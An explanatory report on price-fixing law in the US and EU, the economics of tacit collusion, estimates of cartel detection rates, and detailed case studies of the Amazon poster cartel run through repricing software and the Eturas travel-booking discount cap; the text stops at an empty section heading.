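# Price-fixing through shared algorithms, and whether coordination by one AI adviser would be caught

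## What counts as price-fixing and how cartels are usually found

Price-fixing is when competing sellers set their prices together instead of each deciding alone. Firms that do this form a cartel, and their customers pay a supracompetitive price, meaning one above what independent competition would produce. Most countries forbid price-fixing. Since about 2010, authorities have also pursued firms that coordinated through software rather than in meetings, including poster sellers on Amazon, Lithuanian travel agencies and American landlords. A shared AI adviser, meaning one AI model or service that advises several competing firms, would be a further step in this direction. Its clients might not be breaking the law, which forbids less than most people expect. Neither high prices nor identical prices are illegal in themselves.

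### The American rule

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court early on read the section as covering only unreasonable restraints, because any contract restrains the people who sign it and a literal reading would outlaw most of commerce. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, recently described the doctrine in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about casino hotels and their pricing software. Anyone who sues under Section 1 has to show that firms made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

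"Agreement" has a broader meaning in price-fixing law than in everyday speech, and it doesn't have to be written or formal. Judges look for a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", and they accept circumstantial evidence of it because outsiders rarely get direct evidence. The shared commitment must still exist, so a shopkeeper who sees a rival's price and decides to match it has not made an agreement.

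Judges assess most restraints under the rule of reason, which means they study the market and weigh the harm to competition against any benefits the firms can show. A few kinds of agreement are so reliably harmful that courts treat them as illegal per se, without this weighing. The standard example is an agreement between competitors to fix prices, so price-fixing cases are mostly about whether there was an agreement at all. A violation is a felony, with maximum penalties of $100 million for a company and $1 million and ten years in prison for a person, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute, *15 U.S.C. § 1*.

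That question gets harder when the firms never dealt with each other directly. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, a common supplier, agent or customer (the hub) deals separately with each competitor (the spokes). Suppose five bakeries in a town hire the same consultant, who tells each of them to charge four dollars a loaf, and they all do. They have fixed prices if each took the advice on the understanding that the other four would do the same. That understanding is an agreement among the bakeries, which lawyers call the rim of the wheel. If every bakery took the advice for its own reasons, there is no cartel, even though the contracts and the price of bread are the same. In the casino-hotel case, the trial judge found no rim in the guests' complaint, but the Third Circuit judges found that the guests had plausibly alleged one.

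### How prices stay high without an agreement

It may seem odd that the law lets identical high prices pass. The reason is partly economic, and a small sum shows it.

Two sellers offer the same product. At the high price they each earn 50 a period. If one undercuts the other slightly, it takes all the customers and earns 100, once. The other seller then cuts its own price, competition drives the profit out of the market, and both earn nothing from then on. Let *d* be what a seller thinks one unit of next period's profit is worth today. Keeping the price high is worth

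50 + 50*d* + 50*d*² + … = 50 / (1 − *d*)

and undercutting is worth 100. The high price holds as long as 50 / (1 − *d*) is at least 100, which means *d* of one half or more. Any seller that values next period's profit at half of today's, or higher, does better by leaving the price alone. If a period is a week or a month, nearly every business passes that test. The two sellers need never have spoken. Economists call this tacit collusion: prices stay above the competitive level because each firm expects its rivals to react.

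This calculation assumes that each seller can see what the other charges and can punish a price cut. If the victim takes two periods to notice, the undercutter earns 100 twice, and *d* has to be at least 0.71 for the high price to survive. If the victim never notices, or has no spare stock to retaliate with, nothing deters undercutting. The threshold also rises with the number of sellers. If a cut is noticed after one period, *d* has to be at least two thirds with three sellers splitting the same 100, and nine tenths with ten, because each seller's share gets smaller while an undercutter still earns 100.

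The Third Circuit judges gave the same account in words. In a market with few sellers, each may hesitate to cut its price because the others can easily notice and cut theirs too, so prices can stay or even rise above the competitive level with no "overt concerted action". Courts do not want to punish a firm for a decision it made independently. It is also hard to see what a judge could order the firm to do instead, since no seller can sensibly ignore its rivals' prices.

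The sum leaves out how the sellers arrive at the high price in the first place. Firms that do not talk have to signal, by raising a price and waiting to see who follows, and the Supreme Court in 1993 called such signals a "blunt and imprecise" way of cooperating. Real firms have therefore often found it worth the legal risk to talk. Pricing software could make talking less necessary, because it can watch rivals continuously and respond at once, and the Third Circuit judges were plainly worried about this. But the judges also cited work by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found in 2019 that better forecasts of demand make undercutting more tempting at the moments when customers will pay most.

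### What turns parallel prices into evidence

Because parallel prices have an innocent explanation, a US claimant without direct proof must bring something more. Courts call the extra evidence plus factors, and the Third Circuit lists three main kinds:

- a motive to fix prices;
- conduct against the firm's own interest, meaning conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market;
- signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as assurances exchanged between rivals.

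The list is open-ended, and some items carry more weight than others. Where there are only a few sellers, the first two kinds of evidence tend to describe little more than the market itself. Every firm in such a market has a motive to keep prices up, and the calculation above shows that declining to undercut can serve a firm's own interest, even though it looks like a sacrifice. Evidence of the third kind, or some act that firms watching each other cannot explain, therefore tends to decide the case. A likely example of such an act is passing confidential current prices to a competitor, which is not illegal per se but which judges treat as a "facilitating practice" that can support an inference of agreement.

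How much a claimant must show also depends on the stage of the lawsuit. When defendants ask a judge to dismiss a case at the outset, the judge assumes the complaint's factual claims are true and decides only whether they make an agreement plausible. The claimant must meet a higher standard later, when the agreement has to be proved. A judge who lets a case continue has therefore not found that anyone fixed prices.

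### The European rule

Article 101 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* covers agreements between firms, decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices", where their object or effect is to restrict competition. Its first example is fixing prices "directly or indirectly". The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors define an agreement as a concurrence of wills to cooperate. In a concerted practice, the firms have reached no agreement but "knowingly substitute practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition".

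The second category gives European authorities more room than American ones have. The EU's Court of Justice explained its limits in a 2016 ruling on Lithuanian travel agencies, which EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces in full. Each firm must decide its market policy independently. It may not have direct or indirect contact with a competitor that influences the competitor's conduct or reveals its own plans, if the object or effect is to distort normal competition. A concerted practice requires concertation between the firms, subsequent conduct on the market, and a causal link between the two. The court presumes the link when firms have exchanged information and stay in business, because it assumes they take into account what they learned. Telling a competitor about next month's prices can therefore be an offence in itself, whereas an American court would treat it as evidence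 from which to infer one. In some circumstances, a firm that reads a message about a common plan and stays silent may count as a participant.

Unlike the American per se rule, Article 101(3) allows an exception for arrangements that improve production, distribution or technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the gain, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. The firms must prove that all four conditions are met, which seems very unlikely for a plain price cartel.

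Tacit collusion is also outside the prohibition in Europe. Lovdahl Gormsen, writing in the legal bulletin e-Competitions, cites the EU courts' description of firms that each find it rational to keep prices high over the long term, without an agreement or a concerted practice. The courts' first condition is that each firm can monitor how the others behave, which is also the first condition of the two-seller sum. The Court of Justice accepts that authorities must usually infer collusion from "coincidences and indicia", provided that no other plausible explanation fits. When a few sellers monitor each other, their interdependence is often a plausible alternative explanation.

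### How authorities find cartels

Because price-fixing is secret, most enforcement begins with someone who knows about it or has been harmed by it. The *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026) traces 32% of enforcement actions in 2025 to complaints, 25% to an authority's own initiative, 11% to applications for immunity or leniency and 3% to whistleblowers. The origin of the remaining 29% is unknown. The figures seem to cover all antitrust cases, including abuse of dominance by a single firm, so they probably understate how often cartel cases begin with a confession. A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*, a law firm's review, counts cartels separately and reports that all three British cases in 2025 and two of the European Commission's three began with an immunity or leniency application. This is a very small sample, but it fits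 leniency's general reputation as the authorities' main tool.

Leniency gives each cartel member a reason to report the cartel before another member does. The first firm to report and cooperate can escape its fine entirely, and later ones may get a reduction. In a cartel of car-battery makers, the firm with immunity avoided a reported $1.13 billion in fines.

A firm that reports a working cartel in exchange for leniency gives up the profits it would have gone on earning, as the economists Harrington and Wei point out in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us …?* (2017). Once the cartel has collapsed, the firm has no such profits to lose but still fears punishment. Leniency should therefore be better at exposing cartels that are already falling apart than at breaking up stable ones.

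Leniency also fails when confession is dangerous. Peru offered exemption from sanctions in 1996 but received no applications for more than a decade, possibly because its penal code still allowed prosecutors to charge the people who came forward. The legislature repealed that provision in 2008, and the first application arrived in 2012, according to Galano and García Oré's *Probability of Cartel Detection* (2026). Elsewhere the problem may be private lawsuits, since a firm that confesses to an authority still owes damages to its customers. Linklaters' *Leniency is back* (2025) mentions this as a common theory of why applications dropped. The OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023) puts the fall in its member jurisdictions at 58% between 2015 and 2021. Applications have since recovered, and the OECD (2025) counted 383 in 2023, the most since 2016. The slump may have meant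 that there were fewer cartels or that authorities were missing more of them, as OECD analysts noted of the wider drop in enforcement activity.

Employees can report a cartel even when their employer does not want it reported. The US Justice Department now offers them up to 30% of the resulting fine and made its first award, of $1 million, in January 2026, according to the law firm's review on JD Supra. This also gives companies more reason to confess, because an employee might report the cartel first.

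Customers complain when prices move strangely. Harrington and Wei suggest that a sudden price drop can expose a cartel just as a rise can, because the drop shows buyers how much they had been overpaying. They also expect industrial customers to be better at spotting collusion than shoppers. A factory that buys steel every month has a purchasing department and a file of old quotations, which someone booking a hotel room lacks.

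Searches of business premises, or dawn raids, generally come after one of these leads. Officials arrive unannounced and look for emails, notes and spreadsheets that show the firms dealing with each other, and a single raid can turn up more than one cartel. The main method that needs no informant is screening, which uses statistical tests to find signs of collusion in prices or other market data, such as bids that move together too neatly. The OECD recommends that authorities combine leniency with active tools of this sort, and gives the analysis of public procurement data as an example. Even a perfect screen would detect only a pattern in prices and could not show whether an agreement lay behind it, and the law requires an agreement.

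### How many cartels get caught

Authorities want to estimate a cartel's chance of getting caught because they use it to set fines. If a cartel gains 10 million and has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the fine has to reach 40 million before price-fixing stops being profitable on average. Peru's competition authority follows this formula and for years used probabilities between 30% and 100% that, according to Galano and García Oré, had no apparent empirical basis.

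Most published estimates go back to a method that Bryant and Eckard introduced in 1991. It assumes that new cartels form at a steady rate and that each existing cartel has the same chance of ending in any given year, however old it is. The yearly chance of ending is then roughly one divided by the average lifetime. Most studies find that discovered cartels lasted five to seven years on average, which gives a yearly chance of 14% to 20%. Bryant and Eckard used data from 184 American convictions. Combe and colleagues repeated the exercise for the EU, Garcia-Verdugo and colleagues for Spain, and Galano and García Oré for Peru, while Ivaldi and colleagues made an estimate for more than twenty developing countries. Park and colleagues used Bayesian statistics to estimate the chance of a sanction in the United States, and Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, used a technique from ecology.

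| Where | Study | Estimated chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1961–88 | Bryant and Eckard | 13–17% |
| EU, 1969–2007 | Combe and colleagues | about 13% |
| EU, 1985–2005 | Ormosi | mostly under 20%, often under 10% |
| Developing countries, 1995–2013 | Ivaldi and colleagues | 24% |
| United States | Park and colleagues | 11–23% |
| Spain | Garcia-Verdugo and colleagues | 10.7% |
| Peru, 1992–2024 | Galano and García Oré | 18–31% |

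The American result of 13% to 17% is a cartel's chance of being caught in a given year. Lawyers and economists often mistakenly quote it as the share of cartels that are ever caught. A cartel with a 15% chance of discovery each year has about a 62% chance of discovery within six years.

Harrington and Wei found a deeper fault, and admitted that one of them had made the same mistake in earlier work. A cartel can end because an authority catches it or because its members fall out. The combined chance of either ending can be estimated from the lifetimes of discovered cartels, and they put it at about 17% a year, but the chance of each cannot. In their simplest model, if the chance of discovery is 15% a year and the chance of collapse is 2%, about 12% of cartels are never caught. If those chances are reversed, about 88% are never caught, yet the lifetimes in the court records would be the same.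 Estimates from this method are therefore at best upper limits on the rate of detection, and they don't show what share of cartels is never found.

Cartels that get caught may also not be typical. Those that are easy to discover end sooner and are overrepresented in the records, which makes cartels look shorter-lived than they are. Others collapse from internal disputes before anyone notices them, and their absence from the records makes cartels look longer-lived. Harrington and Wei judged the net distortion to be modest.

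Ormosi adapted a method for estimating animal populations instead of using cartel lifetimes. An ecologist who marks 50 fish, releases them, and later finds 5 marked ones in a fresh catch of 50 can guess that the lake holds about 500. Ormosi applied a more elaborate version to 492 firms that the European Commission had caught in cartels, 94 of them more than once, and used the repeat captures to estimate how likely such a firm was to be caught in each year. The rate varied, with peaks around 1993 and 1998 that may reflect new leniency programmes. The estimate is again a ceiling, because a firm that has never been caught cannot appear in the data. Ormosi concludes in the abstract that authorities discover less than a fifth of all cartels, which is a stronger claim than yearly rates for known offenders can support.

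In later work, Davies and Ormosi measured harm instead of counting cartels. By their cautious estimate, detected cartels account for at most a sixth of the total harm that cartels could do, and undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones. The law deters the rest. These figures come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions.

The nearest thing to a full count of cartels comes from Finland, which allowed them until the early 1990s, so they had no reason to hide. More than 900 joined the country's cartel register between 1959 and 1993. Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen used the register to estimate that more than 90% of Finnish manufacturing was in some kind of cartel by the end of the 1980s. In *Shadow business* (2018), an article from the American Economic Association, Toivanen was sure that the share had fallen since the ban but doubted that it was down to single digits.

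## The Amazon poster cartel: Topkins, Trod and GB eye

The US Justice Department's first prosecution of an online cartel that used pricing software concerned wall posters sold on Amazon. The defendants were David Topkins, an executive at a Californian art retailer; Trod, an online toy shop in Birmingham, England; and Trod's director, Daniel Aston. British officials separately pursued Trod for a longer-running deal with GB eye, a poster maker in Sheffield. In both cases, competitors talked and agreed on prices before turning to software. The British record is much fuller because GB eye confessed and handed over its emails.

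Several sellers can offer the same product on one Amazon page, and the cheapest offer usually appears at or near the top, so a seller charging a few pence more can lose the sale. GB eye's products had about 16,000 listings on the British site alone, too many for a person to watch. Sellers like these buy repricing software, which collects rivals' prices and adjusts the seller's own price by rules the seller has chosen. The programs in these cases were ordinary commercial products, and the rules were simple, such as "go 25p below the cheapest rival".

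### The American prosecutions

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2015), Topkins admitted that he discussed prices with people at rival poster sellers from as early as September 2013 until about January 2014. They agreed to fix and raise the prices of certain posters on Amazon's US marketplace, and to adopt specific pricing algorithms so that their prices would change in step. In the formal charge, the department's *Information* (2015), prosecutors added that Topkins wrote the code that made his employer's repricing software follow the agreement. The sellers also exchanged information on prices and sales, partly to check that everyone was complying.

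The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Case Highlights DOJ Focus, Extradition Efforts in Ecommerce Price-Fixing Conspiracy* (2019), described the shared rule from the court records. The algorithm found the lowest price among sellers outside the cartel and set every member's price slightly below it. The members still undercut outsiders but no longer undercut each other. An outsider's price therefore limited what the cartel could charge, at least on pages where an outsider was selling.

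Topkins and the prosecutors agreed that the scheme had affected only $575,000 of his employer's commerce. The federal sentencing guidelines set the fine at one to five percent of that figure, with a minimum of $20,000, so the range was $20,000 to $28,750. The guideline range for prison was six to twelve months. Prosecutors recommended only the minimum fine, and Topkins promised to hand over documents, give interviews and testify in the wider investigation. The court fined him $20,000.

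A grand jury indicted Aston and Trod under seal in August 2015. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2015) describes the same sequence of conversations, agreement, algorithms and monitoring, over the same five months. A year later, the Department's *Online Retailer Pleads Guilty for Fixing Prices of Wall Posters* (2016) announced Trod's guilty plea. Trod agreed to pay a $50,000 fine on $175,000 of commerce.

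Aston avoided arrest for longer. Spanish police caught him on his honeymoon in May 2018, and he spent more than five months in custody. A Spanish court refused to extradite him, according to Morgan Lewis, but he then travelled to California voluntarily to face the charge. He pleaded guilty on 17 January 2019 and was sentenced to six months, with credit for the time in Spain. He served the rest under supervised release, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Pleads Guilty to Price Fixing; Sentenced to Six Months* (2019). The department put a lot of effort into a case about a few months of poster sales, and it openly meant its announcement as a warning to other fugitives.

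### A supplier that undercut its own customer

The British cartel was between GB eye, a poster wholesaler, and Trod, a customer that resold its posters on Amazon. In about March 2010 GB eye began selling directly on Amazon as well, and its wholesale customers soon complained that it was undercutting them. Trod, its largest independent online customer, complained most strongly. The CMA (2016), the UK's competition authority, described what followed in a decision that was based largely on the two firms' emails and left out the names of the individuals.

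In March 2011 the employee who ran GB eye's online sales spoke to a senior manager at Trod and agreed to stop cutting some prices. GB eye's orders fell from 416 on the Monday before to 231 on the Monday after. The employee looked for a less damaging arrangement, and the two men agreed to a one-month trial in which neither firm would undercut the other on Amazon UK.

Within days Trod and GB eye were accusing each other of cheating. On 24 March the Trod manager complained that GB eye had not raised its prices on the best-selling posters and had lowered some. "I guess I was right to wait and not trust you," he wrote. The GB eye employee replied that he had raised prices on the agreed list the night before, either to £3.94 or to 25p below the next cheapest seller, and that Trod was still cheaper. He had then cut about five products to Trod's price to see whether Trod's repricing software would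 respond, and the software had undercut him again. That evening the Trod manager checked the software, found that it had not saved GB eye on its list of sellers to ignore, and apologised. By the next morning most of Trod's prices had gone up.

On 25 March, the GB eye employee wrote to his colleagues that the plan was to match Trod wherever possible and to "put prices up and share the sales". He had tried it by hand on 30 products with good results, and he told another colleague to raise prices as high as possible. But doing it by hand meant checking thousands of listings every day, so he started looking for software. In one of their early calls about the deal, his competitor at Trod had told him that such programs existed.

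The arrangement almost ended before GB eye's new software went live. On 10 April the Trod manager sent GB eye's directors a list of products that were still priced wrongly, called their employee a liar, and said he was taking GB eye off Trod's ignore list and would go back to selling its posters at a loss. He also asked for a meeting to make the arrangement work. GB eye tested the software offline on 13 April and put it live the next day, when the employee told colleagues that GB eye now had the same price as Trod on 99% of its listings.

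### What the two programs did

The firms used different programs from different suppliers, with different settings. GB eye's program normally set prices 25p below the cheapest rival's, an amount GB eye later changed, but never below a minimum that GB eye had set. However, a setting called rule 55 made the program match a named seller's price instead of undercutting it if that seller was the cheapest. GB eye entered Trod's Amazon identification number in that setting.

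Trod used the ignore list in its pricing program. The program adjusted prices every 15 minutes under what its supplier called "compete rules", such as undercutting rivals by some percentage. Those rules did not apply to sellers on the ignore list.

Suppose that, without these exceptions, the programs took turns to undercut each other by 25p, with one cut every 15 minutes, starting from £3.94. GB eye would go to £3.69, Trod to £3.44, and so on. After five cuts, or an hour and a quarter, the price would be £2.69. A sixth would take it below £2.59, the least GB eye would accept for a large poster in March 2011. The agreement stopped this. If Trod charged £3.99 and nobody else was cheaper, GB eye charged £3.99 too.

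The promise not to undercut applied only where no third party was cheaper. If a third seller offered the poster at £3.75, GB eye could drop its price to £3.50 under the original setting, even though this also undercut Trod. Trod could respond to the third seller in its own way. The CMA accepted that the two firms did sometimes compete on price. As in the American scheme, customers were better protected when someone outside the cartel was selling the same poster.

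Where Trod and GB eye were the only sellers on a page, the only limits on the price were the maximum prices each had entered. Trod's program could go to Trod's maximum, and GB eye's program would raise its price to follow. In February 2012 Trod's software supplier corrected a fault that had left GB eye off the ignore list, and a technician reported that the price of the first product checked had gone to the maximum.

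This only worked if GB eye's ceiling was at least as high as Trod's. If it was lower, GB eye's program stopped there and undercut Trod, even if nobody meant to cheat. In June 2011 the Trod manager told GB eye that its mini posters were too cheap, and gave Trod's own maximum of £5.09 including postage. The GB eye employee answered that the recommended price was £1.99 before postage, and that the poster came to £4.24 even on GB eye's own website, but he was happy to raise the ceiling. The firms still had to discuss the limits before the programs could keep their prices aligned.

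### How each side caught the other deviating

Prices on Amazon are public, so each firm could see at once when the other was cheaper. In the two-seller calculation from the previous section, a cheater could therefore expect to earn the extra profit for hours at most, which makes cheating hardly worthwhile. Trod could also punish GB eye by taking it off the ignore list, so that Trod's program would start undercutting it again.

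The harder problem was telling cheating from a software fault. In August 2012 Trod complained that GB eye was undercutting it on many products. GB eye said Amazon had changed its data feed, so the program could no longer read sellers' identification numbers. Rule 55 relied on Trod's number, and without it the program treated Trod like any other rival and undercut it.

The repairs took weeks, and the two men began to lose trust in each other. At half past one in the morning on 29 September, the Trod manager wrote that GB eye's software was evidently broken and that he had removed GB eye from the ignore list. Later that day he reported that prices were collapsing. The GB eye employee asked for screenshots, because whenever he looked the prices matched. He had earlier suggested that GB eye only seemed to be undercutting Trod because its program reacted faster to outsiders' price changes, and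 that the difference would disappear once Trod's program caught up. By 5 October he had temporarily dropped the more complex rule and set the program to match the cheapest seller, whoever it was. This lost sales to outsiders but guaranteed that GB eye would not undercut Trod.

The cartel is so well documented mostly because of these quarrels, since the men had little to write about when the software worked. The CMA obtained emails about the arrangement from parts of 2011, 2012 and 2013, and then none until March 2015, a gap of about a year and a half. The GB eye employee explained that the software had kept applying the deal throughout, and that the lack of emails probably meant everything was working. If the software had been more reliable, investigators would have had fewer emails, though the ones in which the firms made the deal would still have existed.

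### How the authorities found out

The British investigation began when GB eye reported itself and applied for immunity, not with a customer's complaint or a statistical test. GB eye received a provisional promise of immunity on 16 July 2015, by which time the arrangement had lasted more than four years. It later gave the CMA a statement, documents, interviews with three employees and a forensic copy of its computer files.

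It is less clear why GB eye came forward when it did. The Topkins charge, which the Justice Department announced on 6 April 2015, seems the most likely trigger, since leniency favours the firm that confesses first. But the CMA gave no reason in its decision, and the timing could be a coincidence. The cartel did not stop immediately after the announcement. On 16 April the two firms arranged a phone call, and within the hour a Trod employee asked the company's software supplier to put GB eye back on the ignore list. The last email between the firms that the CMA cited is from 1 July, and GB eye applied for leniency about two weeks later.

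On 1 December 2015 CMA officials searched Trod's offices and a private home, while West Midlands Police carried out searches for the Justice Department. Trod went into administration the following March and admitted the infringement in July. The CMA fined Trod £163,371 after a 20% discount for settling, according to its case page, *Online sales of posters and frames*. GB eye paid no fine. Aston undertook not to act as a director of any UK company for five years, the first time the CMA had disqualified anyone for breaching competition law, according to TheBusinessDesk's *Birmingham businessman investigated by the FBI banned as company director*.

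The public record does not show what started the American investigation. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the Topkins charge, *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing* (2015), attributed the case to a continuing investigation of the online wall décor industry. Prosecutors described it the same way in later press releases and did not mention an informant, a complaint or a leniency application. In *FBI Says Amazon Sellers Used Algorithm in Price-Fixing Scheme*, the freelance writer Utter called the poster case an offshoot of a separate investigation, but the supporting quotation refers to the same wall décor investigation.

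In a second-hand report based on the San Francisco Appeal, the trade publication PYMNTS identified Topkins's employer as Art.com. It said he lost his job there in January 2014, along with two business partners, after someone had "interrogated" him about unspecified trade practices. The charged conspiracy ended that month. Art.com may have discovered the scheme, dismissed those it held responsible and gone to the authorities. That would fit Morgan Lewis's count of the prosecutions, which covered two executives and one company, Trod. But investigators might equally have contacted Art.com first, and prosecutors can decline to charge an employer for reasons unrelated to leniency.

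Prosecutors filed the charge fifteen months after the conspiracy ended, and Art.com's own questioning may have ended it. Perkins Coie's *E-Retailers Beware*, another law firm's note, makes the authorities look faster than they were by emphasizing that the conspiracy had lasted only months before it was challenged. Trod's deal with GB eye ran on Amazon's British site throughout the conspiracy and continued for another year and a half after it ended.

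### Why the software raised no new legal question

To convict Topkins, prosecutors had to show that a conspiracy existed, that he knowingly joined it and that it affected interstate commerce. The offence did not depend on how the conspirators changed their prices, so the legal result would have been the same if a clerk had typed in each new price. They had already made the agreement in conversation, and the code was evidence of how they carried it out.

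The British test is worded differently but produced the same result. UK law forbids both agreements and concerted practices, which the CMA defined much as EU law does. The CMA found that the firms' conduct was an agreement, a concerted practice or both, and did not have to decide which. It relied mainly on the emails of March 2011 and the GB eye employee's testimony to show that the firms had made the deal. Records of rule 55 and the ignore list confirmed that each firm had carried it out.

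Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob" and asking whether the conduct would still be legal, in a speech quoted in Conversable Economist's blog post *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2017). If two poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other and hired Bob to change their prices, the case would have been easy to decide. The law professors Ezrachi and Stucke, who worry about pricing algorithms in other settings, also called collusion that humans agree on and technology carries out legally "unremarkable" in *Algorithmic Collusion* (2017).

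The test works here because there was so much evidence of what the humans had agreed. If there had been no calls or emails, the same entries under rule 55 and on the ignore list, and the same prices, could have resulted from separate decisions. GB eye had a good reason to stop undercutting Trod, which was an important customer, and Trod might have decided independently not to start a price war with a supplier. A setting that spares one named competitor would still look suspicious, and an American claimant would surely offer it as a plus factor, but it would have an innocent explanation. According to Morgan Lewis's summary, the Justice Department's stated position is that firms which happen to use the same pricing algorithm and independently arrive at similar prices break no law.

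GB eye's software supplier had helped it configure the program, including the rule that matched Trod's prices. The CMA considered investigating whether the supplier had facilitated the agreement but decided that this was not an administrative priority, which left the supplier's legal position unsettled.

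## Eturas: a discount cap sent through a shared booking system

The poster sellers agreed on prices in calls and emails and then used software to carry out the deal. The Lithuanian Competition Council (2012) found that 30 travel agencies had coordinated their discounts "without any direct contact". They all took bookings through the same online system. In August 2009 Eturas, the company that ran the system, announced that it was capping their discounts. The courts had to decide whether an agency had joined a cartel if it received the announcement, did nothing and went on using the system.

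### The vote and the cap

Eturas held the exclusive rights to the booking system, E-TURAS. Agencies bought a licence and built the system into their own websites, where customers booked package holidays through a standard form. An agency earned a commission on each holiday and could attract customers by giving up part of it as a discount. The Competition Council considered these discounts essentially the only way the agencies competed on price.

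Suppose a holiday costs €1,000 and the agency's commission is €100. If the agency cuts its discount from 4% to 3%, it keeps €70 of its commission instead of €60. The customer pays about 1% more, which few people would notice, but the agency's income from the booking rises by a sixth.

On 25 August 2009 the director of Eturas sent an email titled "Vote", asking whether the online discount should be cut from 4% to between 1% and 3%. The email went to several agencies, or at least one, according to the Court of Justice's judgment as reproduced by EU Law Radar. The judges did not mention any replies.

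Two days later, at 12:20, the system's administrator sent a message through E-TURAS's internal mail. The administrator wrote that Eturas had considered the agencies' "statements, proposals and wishes" and would now allow online discounts of 0% to 3%, a cap that would help to "preserve the amount of the commission" and "normalise the conditions of competition". At 2 pm, an hour and forty minutes after the message, the system would automatically reduce any higher discount to 3%. The administrator advised agencies that had advertised a higher rate to change their advertisements.

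As with ordinary email, an agency had to log in to the internal mail and open the message to read it. Investigators established that the message had gone to at least two of the agencies, which is weak evidence for a case against 30. Nothing in the licence contract allowed Eturas to alter an agency's prices, so the agencies could argue that Eturas had acted on its own, but they also had good grounds to object to the cap.

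After the change, an agency could still give a discount of more than 3%, but only by taking extra technical steps. Eight agencies advertised a 3% discount on their websites, and a window showed it to customers when they booked.

In hub-and-spoke terms, Eturas was the hub and the agencies were the spokes. The licence contracts between them were ordinary and lawful. The message mattered because any agency that read it learned that its competitors faced the same cap and that the cap was meant to protect everyone's commission. If there was a rim connecting the agencies, it consisted of that shared knowledge and their silence.

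### An informant and thirty fines

In 2010 one of the agencies told the Competition Council that users of the system were coordinating their discounts. The Council later identified the agency as 700LT and gave it immunity. As in the British poster case, the investigation began with a report from a participant. The discounts were on public websites, so a customer or a statistical screen could in principle have detected that E-TURAS agencies had stopped advertising discounts above 3%. But a common ceiling could also come from a software setting that nobody had discussed. To rule out that explanation, the Council needed the message, and users of the system were most likely to have it.

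In June 2012 the Council found that 30 agencies and Eturas had taken part in an unlawful practice from 27 August 2009 until the end of March 2010. It fined Eturas and every agency except 700LT. The fines totalled 5,433,000 litas (about €1.57 million) and depended partly on each company's sales. Megaturas owed 2,090,700 litas, more than a third of the total, while Grand Voyage owed 1,900. Eturas, which the Council identified as the initiator and without which there would have been no cap, owed 51,100 litas (about €15,000), less than 1% of the total.

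The Council argued that each agency using the system could reasonably assume the others would also keep to 3%. In its view, by staying on the system without objecting, the agencies had let each other know what discounts they would give in future and had expressed a common intention, and the system had made meetings unnecessary. The Council also argued that a careful business could not ignore messages about the tools it worked with.

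The agencies answered that Eturas had acted unilaterally. Some said they had never received or read the message, because E-TURAS accounted for a tiny part of their turnover. They said they had stayed on the system because there was no alternative and building their own would have cost too much. They also pointed out that they could still give individual clients loyalty discounts.

A court in Vilnius sided with the Council in April 2013 but cut the total of the fines by 57%. Raidla Lejins & Norcous' *Lithuanian Competition Law News* (2013), a law firm's newsletter, gives the reasons. The judges took 20% off the basic fine of nearly every company for helping the investigation. The agencies got another 40% off because none of them had done anything active, some might not have been familiar with such a new sales channel, and they had sold very few holidays through it, if any. But if an agency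 barely knew the system, it is hard to see how its silence there could have expressed an intention.

Both sides appealed to Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court, which had doubts about the evidence. It was mainly a presumption that the agencies had read the message, or should have, and had understood its consequences. Some agencies admitted knowing what the message said, and others denied it. Some had sold their first holiday through E-TURAS only after the cap was in place, and some had sold none at all. But the agencies knew or should have known that competitors used the same system, so there was reason to expect some care from them. In January 2014 the court asked the Court of Justice whether it could presume that the agencies knew of the message and that their silence meant they agreed.

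### Did the agency know?

In its judgment of 21 January 2016, the Court of Justice separated two issues that the Council had largely treated as one: whether an agency knew of the message and, if so, whether it took part in a concerted practice.

The authority has to prove the infringement, but EU law does not specify how much evidence is needed to show that someone has read a message. The court left that to national law, within two limits. National rules must not make it impossible or excessively difficult to enforce the ban on cartels, so judges must accept indirect evidence if it is "objective and consistent". The rules must also respect the presumption of innocence, so a judge cannot conclude merely from the fact that Eturas sent the message that an agency ought to have known its contents.

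If other evidence points the same way, a judge may still rely on the sending of the message to presume that the agency knew of it from the day Eturas sent it. The agency must then have a fair chance to rebut this, for example by proving that it never received the message, did not look at that part of the system, or looked only some time later. Proving that it read the message late would presumably shorten the infringement without removing it. The court added that judges may not demand excessive or unrealistic steps from the agency, which seems right, since it is hard to prove that nobody in an office opened a message.

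### Did it go along?

The court decided the second issue using its case law on cartel meetings. A firm that attends a meeting where competitors fix prices may be liable if it neither objects openly nor reports it, because its silence encourages the others and makes the cartel harder to discover. The court applied the same reasoning to the mailbox, so an agency that knew of the message and did not object may be presumed to have tacitly assented to the plan.

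The remaining elements are the agency's conduct on the market and the causal link, which the court presumes, as usual, if the agency stays in business. Proof of knowledge therefore establishes most of the case against an agency that carried on as before.

An American claimant would probably have found collusion harder to prove, because a travel agency's failure to answer a notice from its software supplier is weak evidence of a shared commitment.

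The court held in paragraph 45 of the judgment that if the authority cannot establish that an agency knew of the message, it cannot infer participation from the cap's existence alone, unless other objective and consistent evidence shows that the agency tacitly assented. The court gave no examples of such evidence, but a "yes" in reply to the "Vote" email would surely qualify. This may be the most important paragraph for shared software in general. Many programs limit or steer the prices of all their users, and on this reasoning a firm does not join a cartel just by using one.

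### Ways out for an agency that knew

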